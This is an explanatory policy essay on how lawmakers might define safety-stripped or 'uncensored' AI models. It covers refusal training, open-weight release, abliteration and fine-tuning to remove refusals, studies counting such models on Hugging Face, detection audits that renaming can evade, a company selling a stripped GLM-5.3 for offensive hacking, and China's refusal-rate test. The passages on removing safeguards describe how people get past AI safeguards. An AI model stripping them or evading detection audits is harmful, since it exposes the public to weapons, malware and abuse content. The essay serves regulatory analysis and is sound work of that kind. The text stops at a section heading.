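# Can regulation define an "uncensored" or safety-stripped AI model?

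## What is removed from an uncensored model, and what a legal definition must do

An uncensored AI model is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that refuses few requests. Most well-known models decline to help with weapons, malware or child sexual abuse material because their developers trained them to. Anyone who can download a model can undo that training and share the result, called a safety-stripped model. People use such models for security research and pornography, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to plan a bombing. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives saw a demonstration of stripped models, and several governments have written or drafted rules relevant to them.

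A rule of this kind needs a definition that lets an official show whether the rule covers a given model. Such a definition is hard to write because of how developers build models and how other people change them.

### Weights, open release and refusal training

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of learned numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. An NPR report, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, compares them to "knobs and dials in a machine". The developer's computers adjust the weights gradually while training the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and the developer then saves them as a file. Anyone who has that file can run the model and change it.

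The developer of a closed model keeps the file of weights and runs users' requests on its own computers, so it can see the requests and update or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, as Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI have all done. Copies then run on machines the developer does not control, and nobody can recall them. Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source, but the weights are enough to remove refusals. An open-source release should also give outsiders enough information and code to study and modify the system, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains.

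A model trained only to predict text has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers add this tendency in a further round of training, in which large numbers of workers teach the model which prompts to decline. The trained model still answers some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones, and users can sometimes get an answer to a refused request by rephrasing it.

Refusal training also leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes in West Point's terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) between whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it will provide that knowledge, which Hadley calls its disposition. Stripping changes the disposition, so a model that could already help someone build a weapon no longer refuses to, but a model too weak to help remains too weak.

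There are two broad ways to change a finished model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data. Activation editing alters the signals that pass through the model as it runs, or the weights that produce them, without ordinary retraining. People often call it "abliteration" when it is used to remove refusals. Both techniques also have innocent uses. Companies fine-tune models to draft contracts or write up medical notes, and researchers edit activations to learn how models work. A law that banned either technique by name would ban its innocent uses too.

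### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Refusal training is one layer of protection. A company that runs a model as a service usually adds others, such as filters that scan prompts and answers, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for misuse. Government testers already treat this outer layer as separate. When the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared the hacking abilities of leading models in July 2026, they tested the American closed models with "system-level safeguards disabled" to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The versions sold to the public have those safeguards switched on.

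External filters matter little in an open-weight model because a person running it at home can leave them out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes publishing filters alongside the weights as valuable, but calls them "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. The remaining safeguard to strip is the refusal behaviour trained into the weights. The definition in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a survey of how stripped models spread, accordingly covers techniques aimed at that behaviour "rather than external filters or classifiers".

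The distinction between filters and refusals trained into a model's weights matters for drafting. A statute that forbids "removing the safeguards of an AI model" without further detail would, read literally, cover a hobbyist who downloads an unmodified model and runs it without the optional filter, and perhaps a company that swaps one filter for another. A statute that covers only filters would miss every model whose trained refusals have been stripped out. A firm could also put its own filters around a stripped model, in which case an inspector would see refusals when testing the firm's chatbot but not when testing the weights directly.

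### What removal costs and what it does to the model

The best-known measurement of the effort needed to remove guardrails comes from the Financial Times, which worked with Alice, a company that tests AI systems for developers. Its journalists removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's May 2026 report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The report gives examples of such answers but not how often the models gave them, so it is better evidence of how easy removal is than of how thoroughly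 it works.

Removing a model's refusals was already cheap in 2023. Hadley cites research from that year in which less than $200 of fine-tuning cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to roughly one percent. The larger change since then is that removal takes less skill. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that the job used to require a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. Removal has also become faster. The developer of one removal program told the Financial Times that he had stripped Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

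Google did not dispute the finding. It called removal "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and pointed to the safety evaluations it runs before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses what its open models can do and holds back any version that poses a "catastrophic" risk, unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Both accounts describe checks made before release, and neither company offered a way to keep refusals in place afterwards.

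The ten-minute figure is for one model, Llama 3.3, which was more than a year old and well short of the frontier. Hadley describes removal from the largest and most capable models as "uncertain" and says that in many cases it can degrade performance. But the same article reports that people have stripped large open-weight systems within days of release, and that researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. In July 2026 it was not publicly known whether the newest models of that class would resist removal. Such a model is too large for home computers, but Hadley regards this as a logistical barrier that disappears once somebody with enough hardware offers the stripped model as a service. Removal seems to get harder with scale and may produce a worse model, but nothing yet suggests that scale makes it impossible.

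Smaller models also change in ways unrelated to refusing. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two open-weight models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, with stripped copies of each. All four judged, from identical briefings, whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. Over 18 weeks they made 21,600 decisions. The task contained nothing to refuse, and the two originals never refused, so removing only the refusals should not have changed the answers. But the stripped copies predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for the Google model and 7.4 for the Alibaba model. Stated confidence fell slightly in one stripped copy and rose in the other. None of the four models showed any skill at the predictions.

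The result comes from only two pairs of models, with both stripped copies by the same maker, so the size of the shift may not carry over to other models. It still suggests that the law should not treat a stripped model as the original minus its refusals. The developer's safety tests of the original may not apply to the copy, even on subjects where neither would refuse. And because the side effects differ from model to model, an inspector could not use them to identify stripped models.

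### Behaviour and history

"Uncensored" describes how a model behaves (it refuses little), while "safety-stripped" describes its history (somebody deliberately removed or weakened refusals it once had). Writers on the subject often use the terms as synonyms, as 10a Labs do in their opening pages. The confusion does little harm in conversation because many models fit both descriptions, but it would matter in a statute because some models fit only one.

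A model can refuse few requests even if nobody has removed its safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses of uncensored models, classes a model built on an unmoderated base as probably uncensored. Large companies' products can refuse almost as little. The British and American institutes ran hacking tests on Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, while its developer, Moonshot AI, was itself serving the model. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack a simulated corporate network. On a test made up only of hacking tasks, this unmodified commercial model might have looked much like a stripped one.

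Conversely, a stripped model may still refuse. Hadley's article reports a pilot benchmark in which 27 models received requests for help with terrorism, one question at a time and with no second attempt. Of the two stripped models tested, one complied with every request and the other with 89 percent. Somebody could also strip a model and later train it to refuse again, in which case its behaviour would not reveal that it had been stripped.

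The ordinary models in the benchmark also fell far short of a perfect score. Across the whole sample, only 57 percent of responses were full refusals. In another 15 percent, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when only the stated reason for the request changed, from intent to cause harm to research. So there is no natural point at which a refusing model becomes an uncensored one. A legislator who defines the category by behaviour has to choose a cut-off, and which side of it a model falls on will depend on how the examiner words the prompts.

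A definition based on a model's history avoids the cut-off but raises the question of intent. Casper and colleagues note that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a fairly safe model. A downstream modifier, meaning a person or company that changes a model someone else developed, might tune one for customer service and weaken its refusals without noticing. If the law covers only deliberate removal, it doesn't apply to this modifier, and a prosecutor must prove in every other case that the removal was deliberate. If the law covers any weakening, many ordinary businesses must test for a change they never meant to make.

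### Four questions for any criterion

Whatever criterion a legislator chooses, four questions show how well it would work.

1. Does the criterion catch stripped models?
2. Does it spare harmless ones?
3. Can an inspector verify it from the weights alone?
4. Is there someone within reach to enforce it against?

A legal definition must cover stripped models whose makers want to avoid detection. A person who has removed a model's refusals can also change its name or description, or switch to another removal technique. A definition based on one technique would miss models stripped with another. The technique also affects what an examiner can detect. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) reports that safety training leaves a measurable structure in a model's internal signals, and that different removal methods alter this structure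 in different ways. In one of the models Messenger examined, the behaviour had changed but the structure was intact.

Sparing harmless models is harder because some people have good reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Schwartz, whose company warns about stripped models, accepts that they help in catching criminals and in cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. The developer of the removal program mentioned above makes a political objection, arguing that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable and that unrestricted models should not be available only to the powerful. Even a legislator who rejects that argument can see that a model that refuses little does not necessarily do harm. A loose definition would also cover the much larger number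 of models that people have fine-tuned for everyday purposes.

A legal criterion based on a model's behaviour is easier to verify than one based on its history. Anyone who has the weights and a computer able to run them can put questions to the model and count the refusals, but the file doesn't record the model's history in a form that an inspector can simply read off. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) is the most direct attempt to recover that history, using an audit that combines two measurements of a model's internals. The audit was tested on 57 stripped models and 37 harmless modifications, and it caught 53 of the 57. Both measurements compare the suspect model with the original from which it came, so the audit can't be run on the suspect weights alone. An authority that wanted to rely on it would need authenticated originals, probably supplied by the developers.

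The other difficulty is false alarms. At the setting that caught 53 of the 57, the audit also flagged about 14 percent of the harmless modifications. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 modified models were stripped, an inspector would correctly flag about 46 and wrongly flag about 133. These proportions support Hurtado's recommendation to treat a flag as a reason for review, since it would be weak evidence for penalising anyone.

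Regulators must enforce rules against people or companies, and those easiest to find are often the least responsible. The original developer is easy to identify but did not strip the model and cannot recall the weights. The person who did may be anonymous and in another country. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution across jurisdictions, which makes accountability hard to assign. A hosting site can delete a file, but according to 10a Labs, other users repackage each stripped model 2.4 times on average, so copies usually remain elsewhere. Companies that run models for paying customers are better placed to act, and Hadley wants them to check customers who run stripped models at scale. Regulators have practically no way to reach a private user who runs a copy on a laptop, because there is no account or log to trace.

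### Six criteria

Lawmakers, companies and researchers have used or proposed six criteria for deciding which models a rule should cover.

- Label: the rule covers a model if the people who make or sell it call it uncensored.
- Behavioural test: the rule covers a model if it refuses too few of a fixed set of prompts.
- Provenance: the rule covers a model if the record of which model it came from, who changed it and by what training shows the kind of modification the law describes.
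- Purpose: the rule covers a model or a tool if somebody built or supplies it for a forbidden use.
- Tamper resistance: the rule falls on the original developer, who must release only models whose safeguards take at least a set amount of effort to remove.
- Capability: the rule covers a model if, with its safeguards gone, it could do things above a set level of danger, known as a capability threshold.

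## Models labelled uncensored on hosting sites, and a company that sells one

The simplest way to define an uncensored model is as one whose maker calls it uncensored. People who publish stripped models usually want others to use them, so they put "uncensored", "unfiltered" or a similar word in the model's name, tags or description. An official could apply a rule based on these labels by reading the model's web page, without running the model or knowing its history.

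Most of these models are on Hugging Face, the largest site for publishing AI models. It hosted over 2.9 million models of all kinds in July 2026, according to the research group AI Forensics. Three studies have tried to count the uncensored ones, mainly from their names and descriptions, because testing every model was not practical. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Zilong Lin and colleagues, a language model takes at least ten minutes to install, and the site had 700,000 of them by June 2024. Installing them one after another on a single machine would take more than 13 years, not counting the time needed to test them.

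### Three searches

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for 18 terms that suggest missing safeguards. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, the site's word for a model's page and files, from 1,303 accounts. Sokhansanj then put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of these models and to five unmodified ones, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-5 agreed with Sokhansanj's own reading 99.7 percent of the time about whether the model had complied. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. (10a Labs, citing a preprint from the month before, give 74.1 percent for the modified models.)

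The gap shows that the label is informative, since a model whose maker calls it uncensored usually does answer. But Sokhansanj chose the 20 models from different families and favoured large and recent ones, so 80 percent is not an estimate for all 8,608. One of the five unmodified models, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 39 percent of the requests although nobody had labelled it uncensored. Some requests, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence, were unsafe only under Chinese rules. The search terms also included "roleplay", which would bring in models for interactive fiction whose makers may not have removed any safeguards.

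Lin and colleagues tried to identify uncensored models without relying on the label alone. They gathered 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for similar terms, and mapped which models were derived from which and what data each was trained on. They then trained a program on 2,436 models whose status they took as known, half of them uncensored, and used it to infer the status of the rest from these relationships. One model's page, for example, didn't mention safeguards but named a training set full of harmful content, so the program could infer that the model was probably uncensored. It flagged 11,598 models. The researchers tested a sample of 84 of these with 55 harmful prompts, and the models answered 69 percent of them on average, compared with 23 percent for a group of 22 ordinary models.

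The program correctly classified 98.9 percent of the models whose status was known. Keyword matching alone got 74 percent right, and guessing would have got 50 percent. The comparison slightly overstates the program's advantage, because the "known" status itself came from tags, a directory of uncensored models and developers' descriptions of their safety training. The program had learned to reproduce what people write about their models, and some of its mistakes show the risk of relying on that. It flagged Meta's Llama 3.2 1B as uncensored, though that model has had safety training and its page merely warns about the risks of its output. It also missed a model with "uncensored" in its name because the page gave neither a description nor an origin. If the program were used as a legal test, the first mistake would penalise a developer for printing a warning.

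10a Labs ran the broadest search, using 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and checking everything published by 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and kept 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164 were copies compressed to run on an ordinary computer. The rest were 547 merges, which blend several models into one, and 178 harmful datasets.

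### From a count to a definition

The three studies report fairly similar totals but count different things. Two thirds of the 10a Labs total and three quarters of Lin's are compressed copies of other models. Lin and colleagues also include models that never had refusal training. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary early release by the French company Mistral. 10a Labs would exclude it because they count only stripped models. If legislators used the word "uncensored" in a statute without choosing between these meanings, a court would have to decide whether Mistral had broken the law.

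The error rates matter more in law than in research. GPT-5 rejected as false positives 30.3 percent of the candidates that 10a Labs had found, so an official who acted on the search results alone would be wrong about three times in ten. That figure is uncertain, because 10a Labs ran the classifier once, had no person check its work and did not measure how often it erred in either direction. A few hundred mistakes hardly change the overall results of a survey, but a regulator would be ordering the removal of particular files, and the owner of each one could ask for evidence.

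If the law required proof that someone deliberately removed a model's safeguards, the evidence would often be thin. For 21 percent of the originals, or about 730 models, 10a Labs found no sign of the technique used, and for another 17 percent it could identify only the general type. The pages for that 21 percent offer little more than the maker's claim, and anyone can label an untouched model "uncensored" to attract downloads.

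Evasion is the larger problem. An uploader can escape a label rule by renaming a file and deleting a few words from its page, without changing the model's weights. Some operators already rename models for other reasons. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play service with over 14,000 active users that ran two uncensored models under new names, apparently to hide where they came from. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025) describes a video model of an actress whose file name did not mention pornography. Its folder suggested its purpose, because it held many other models clearly intended for making pornography. Lin's map of relationships would still work after some renaming, but it depends on the same pages, and the researchers accept that developers may conceal or falsify what they write there.

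Renaming does hurt the uploader, because users find the model by its label. According to 10a Labs, one of the largest accounts that republish uncensored models picks them by such words. A label rule might therefore reduce casual use by making stripped models harder to find, but it would also make them harder to find for researchers and the host, who rely on the same words. Labels are fairly reliable today partly because uploaders lose little by being honest, and a law that attached penalties to labels would change that.

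### Copies and what takedown could achieve

A host that wanted to remove stripped models would have to deal with both the producers who strip them and the redistributors who republish them. Redistributors take models that producers have made public, compress them and publish them from their own accounts. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, found that only 24 percent of the producers did both, and saw no sign that the two groups coordinate.

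This is where the average of 2.4 repackaged copies per original comes from. One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies by other people, more than nine each, while the remaining originals had just under two each. The copies are in other accounts and file formats, and some are on other sites.

Most producers are small, and 61 percent of the many who published an uncensored model published only one. Redistribution is far more concentrated, and three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that downloads were concentrated too, with five accounts serving 61 percent of the 43 million downloads the site had recorded for the labelled models, and 20 accounts serving 86 percent. One person may download the same file many times, so these figures don't count users. A host that wanted the most effect from the fewest decisions would start with the redistributors.

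Closing the three largest accounts would remove about 4,200 compressed copies but leave nearly 4,000 others, along with the 3,471 originals from which anyone could make more. The largest account takes requests from the public and has automated part of the work, so a successor could probably rebuild the collection. Another of the three has published more than 26,000 models, most of them compressed copies of ordinary models, and closing that account would remove those too.

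One of these accounts, which had published 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models some time after 10a Labs collected their data. 10a Labs write that copies of the models persist elsewhere. This is likely, because several redistributors often work from the same original, but 10a Labs did not go back and count. The case is good evidence that a major account can disappear, but weak evidence about how much of the supply disappeared with it.

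Other hosting sites provide better evidence of persistence. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five of them and found 3,826, or 33 percent. They searched by author and name, so they would have missed renamed copies, and the true share is probably higher. People also copy models from other sites to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) describes an archive of image models from another host, with links to "mirrors" that people had uploaded to Hugging Face. A takedown order that binds only one site does not remove copies on another.

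Takedown can still make stripped models less convenient, and convenience seems to matter. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for applications that use uncensored models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the sharpest increase in the number of stripped models, when compressed copies were becoming easier to install. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that most people who build on these models use whatever is easiest to set up. Taking down the copies that are easiest to install might deter many of them.

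Takedown would deter a skilled criminal much less, because stripping a model is cheap. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but says that is some way from offering the results to everyone (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Takedown would also affect people who mean no harm. 10a Labs classed 25 percent of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious. The other 75 percent could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and included general chatbots and programs for processing documents.

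### What hosts and licences forbid

Hugging Face can remove a model under its own content policy, without a new law. Stokel-Walker reports that the policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Somebody can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for any of those purposes, so the host has to judge what the uploader intended, not just whether the model refuses requests. The most accessible evidence of that intent is what the uploader wrote.

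In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The modified version's name indicated that its safeguards had been stripped for offensive hacking. In November the same account was still offering another stripped GLM-5.3 under an almost identical name that left out the words about hacking, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. It is unclear whether the two files contained the same weights. Models that other accounts advertised for cyberattacks also remained on the site, and Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and kept the others. In July, more than 6,500 models had carried tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

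The policy contains broader powers. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, describes a requirement that users reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A strict reading might cover many stripped models, because a general-purpose model that refuses nothing could write both. The site may also act case by case against models outside its listed categories, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria for this. A private company can run its site that way, but a criminal statute would need criteria, because people have to be able to tell in advance what it forbids.

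In practice the site intervenes much less than its policy allows. Lin and colleagues report that its moderators depend on complaints from users, and that only 16.5 percent of the uncensored models they found carried the site's "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag, which restricts how people reach a model but does not remove it. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that consent is a central idea of the policy, both in what users see and in how people's identities are represented. Consent is a sensible basis for dealing with fake nude pictures of a real person. It helps less with a text model that will explain how to attack a computer network, because there is often no identifiable person whose consent is missing.

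GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy contains a fuller version of the intent test. Reviewers look at a project in context, which can include its configuration, marketing and documentation, the sites it links to, and the help its maintainers give users. Changing a file name would not get a project past a reviewer who looked at all of this. But a person has to study each case, so a host with millions of models could apply the test only to those that somebody had reported.

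Licences are the other private source of rules. Developers often publish weights under terms that list forbidden uses, and some do not allow commercial use. Lin and colleagues checked the licences of 98 uncensored models that they had traced to 52 web services. Twenty-five of the models were not licensed for commercial use, and 25 of the services were using them commercially anyway. Unlike a label, a licence still applies after someone renames the file. But enforcing it is usually up to the developer, who would have to find the renamed copy, show where it came from and decide that the case is worth the expense. Licences are also a poor substitute for safety rules, because a company can offer a stripped model under a permissive licence without breaching it, but may breach a non-commercial licence by charging for a harmless chatbot.

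### AI that "doesn't say no"

Some businesses sell access to stripped models under their own names. One is Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, named after the activation-editing technique. At the end of August 2026 it launched a modified version of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released earlier that month. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reported that the company advertised AI that "doesn't say no" and promoted the new model for offensive hacking work that other models refuse. The company runs the model itself, and customers send it requests rather than downloading the model.

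The choice of model made the launch more serious. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic, that GLM-5.3 was highly capable at hacking and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic sells competing closed models. But the original GLM-5.3 did refuse plain requests. Wright (2026) reports in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that Anthropic's researchers stripped a copy and ran both versions through three public tests of refusal. The original scored about 90 percent on each test and the stripped copy scored 3, 2 and 12 percent, with no significant loss of ability. Abliteration's product may behave somewhat differently from Anthropic's copy.

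A spokesperson for Abliteration told Wright that the company's models will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. If a statute defined an uncensored model as one that refuses nothing, a company that advertises the absence of refusals could cite two such exceptions and argue that the law did not apply.

The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, names the customers it wants:

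- red teams, who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses
- trust and safety teams, who deal with abuse on online platforms
- producers of synthetic training data
- machine-learning researchers
- defence and government contractors.

All of them could have a real use for the product. For instance, a team training a filter to recognise threats needs many examples of threats, and an ordinary model may decline to write them. Ordinary models also refuse some harmless work. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused innocent questions about cybersecurity and biology. But the list only shows whom the company hopes to attract, and its actual customers may differ.

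Customers can also add their own restrictions. The site describes software, under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned.", that checks each request against rules the customer has written. It can allow the request, refuse it, rewrite it, black out parts of it or refer it to someone else, and it records the reason. In one of the site's examples, it refuses to help a user harass a colleague. A bank could use this to control what its staff do with the model, but it would not restrain a customer who wanted no rules. The records go to the customer's own systems, and the company advertises that it retains nothing by default, so an investigator looking for misuse might have to ask the customer under suspicion for them.

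Critics objected mainly to the business. The investor and podcast host Ejaaz Amahadeen called it a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of companies offering well-known models with the safeguards removed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Wright, who reports both reactions, thinks excessive refusals are a real problem but considers removing the safeguards altogether a reckless answer.

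McGuire was right about the federal position. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a framework under which the largest American developers would voluntarily submit new models for a government check before release, but it exempted open-source models. Wright found no federal policy that required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. At a White House meeting on 29 September, technology executives signed a document agreeing that AI companies should "self-police", and President Trump reportedly called the document "morally binding". None of these measures prevented Abliteration from selling its model, and the company had no legal reason to hide what it was selling.

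### Acting against a seller and acting against a file

If Congress passed a rule, Abliteration would be much easier to regulate than a file on Hugging Face, because it has an office, a spokesperson and paying customers. A court could order it to check who its customers are, keep records, block more subjects or close, none of which would work against a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Abliteration's customers never receive the weights, so an order to close would cut all of them off from that copy at once.

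There are also far fewer sellers than files. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. Lin and colleagues searched more widely and confirmed 52 web services that ran on uncensored models, mostly for sexual role-play. An agency could investigate 52 services individually, but not 12,000 repositories. Some services would be abroad, though, and others would not have disclosed their model. Lin's team often had to identify it by monitoring network traffic.

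Closing a seller would achieve less if the same model were available for free, and other stripped versions of GLM-5.3 were on Hugging Face in November. People can run a small model without a seller, but most may be unable to use one too large for home computers. Rules for sellers would therefore be most useful for the largest models, which are generally also the most capable.

Venice, another AI company, is an example of how a seller can lose this control. It offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, alongside products advertised as uncensored. According to 10a Labs, Venice paid a well-known maker of uncensored models to produce one from an open-weight Mistral model, and the new model reportedly refused 2.2 percent of requests. The weights then became public, and other people published 73 repackaged versions. Another 77 projects on GitHub used either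 that model or Venice's paid service, and at least one was a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. A regulator could have placed conditions on Venice when it commissioned the model. An order today could stop Venice from offering the model, but it would not apply to the 73 copies.

The label is a poor basis for the rule, even against a seller. A company that faced penalties for offering "uncensored" AI could quickly change its advertising and keep supplying the same model. Abliteration's website already advertises AI that "does what you allow and nothing you don't", which is a more cautious slogan. To show that a company with such a slogan was still selling a stripped model, a regulator would have to send the model requests and count how many it refused.

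## China's refusal-rate test for chatbots

China already tests chatbots by counting refusals. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company asks it one set of questions it should refuse and another it should answer. The chatbot passes if it refuses at least 95 percent of the first set and at most 5 percent of the second. The test is meant to keep commercial services within Chinese law, including the censorship rules, not to find safety-stripped models. But it shows how refusal behaviour can be turned into a number that a regulator can check.

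### From a technical document to a national standard

The figures appear in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Under the document, a company builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one for the model to refuse and one for it to answer. The first covers 17 kinds of risk, with at least 20 questions on each. The second covers subjects such as China's political system, history and customs, as well as gender, age and health. The company draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank, puts them to the model and counts the refusals.

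In April 2025 the government issued a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the standard is titled, keeps all of these numbers but moves them from the requirements, where TC260-003 listed them, to an appendix marked "for reference". For refusals, its main text requires only that a service refuse "obviously extreme" questions and those that obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. The main text still includes the pass mark for a separate test of what the model writes, in which at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks.

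The duty to refuse also moved from the chapter on services to the chapter on models, but it is unclear whether a block by an outside filter counts as a refusal. For the test of written content, the 2025 standard counts only what the model itself produces, before any other processing. It has no such rule for refusals and doesn't define them. An inspector could therefore pass or fail a stripped model behind a good filter, depending on how they read the standard.

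### Who takes the test and what follows from failing

The test applies to service providers, meaning organisations or individuals who offer generative AI to the public through a chat page, an app or an API. A provider assesses its service when it files with the authorities, and again after important model updates. Under TC260-003, it may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the assessment itself, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for its safety and legal parts must sign the report. The regulator can then hold named people responsible, which it could not do for an anonymous upload to Hugging Face.

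The test's legal force is indirect. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says TC260-003 sets the standard for the security assessment that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires. The letters GB/T mark the national standard as recommended, and neither it nor TC260-003 contains a penalty. Under TC260's rules, a provider that misses a pass mark records that it "does not conform", explains why and describes how it will meet the requirement later. It can also argue that another measure has the same effect.

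The test carries weight because the regulator controls who may launch a service. According to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, most generative models in China need the Cyberspace Administration's approval before public release. Companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions and submit 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. The refusal rate is one piece of evidence in a licensing decision, and officials can weigh a score of 94 percent against everything else they know about the company. A court would have much less discretion if a criminal statute used the same number to define an illegal model.

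The companies that take the test also helped to write it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are among the organisations that drafted the national standard, and *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) describes rules that Beijing worked on with AI companies and formalised in November. The companies' involvement probably made the test practical to run. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introducing its English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition" in the industry.

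### Political and safety questions in one score

Eight of the 17 risks are classed as content that violates "socialist core values". They include incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image and separatism, but also terrorism, violence and pornography. The other nine are kinds of discrimination. A legislator elsewhere might want a model that refuses to help terrorists but does criticise governments, and the Chinese score cannot show whether a model does both.

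The Journal reported that roughly half of the questions companies submitted for refusal concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In a sample of 300 questions with the same balance, a model that refused all 150 political questions could answer 15 of the others and still score 95 percent. A model with only its political refusals removed would score at most 50 percent and fail, even if it refused every other question, including those about violence.

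Only 20 of the 500 questions have to concern terrorism or extremism, so a sample of 300 from a bank with that minimum would contain about 12 of them. A model could answer all 12, refuse everything else and still pass.

The sample may contain no questions about malware or about chemical or biological weapons, which are among the main reasons for concern about stripped models. TC260 told providers in 2024 to pay attention to both, but in a general passage outside the list of risks, and the 2025 standard omits that passage. A company could include such questions under the category for other illegal content, but it doesn't have to.

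Political control can also work without refusals. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a study of three Chinese chatbots, found that they answered questions about the legitimacy of the one-party state with the government's authorised wording, verbatim. Someone counting refusals would probably record these responses as answers. In an experiment that Fortune (2026) describes, researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B further on 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted news. Nearly 80 percent of the time, the retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, where the original had called it an autocracy. The model's answers could change in this way without any change in how often it refused.

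A legislator could avoid the mixture by limiting the question bank to weapons, hacking and child abuse, or by setting a separate pass mark for each subject. But separate marks need many more questions. With 20 questions on a subject and a 95 percent pass mark, a model passes only if it answers no more than one. A model that refuses 90 percent of such questions on average would pass about 39 percent of the time, and one that refuses 97 percent would fail about 12 percent of the time.

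The Chinese test's limit on refusing harmless questions is worth copying, because without it a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse nearly everything. The bank of questions the chatbot is expected to answer must also cover China's political system and history, so a company can't just block every mention of politics.

### What 300 questions can show

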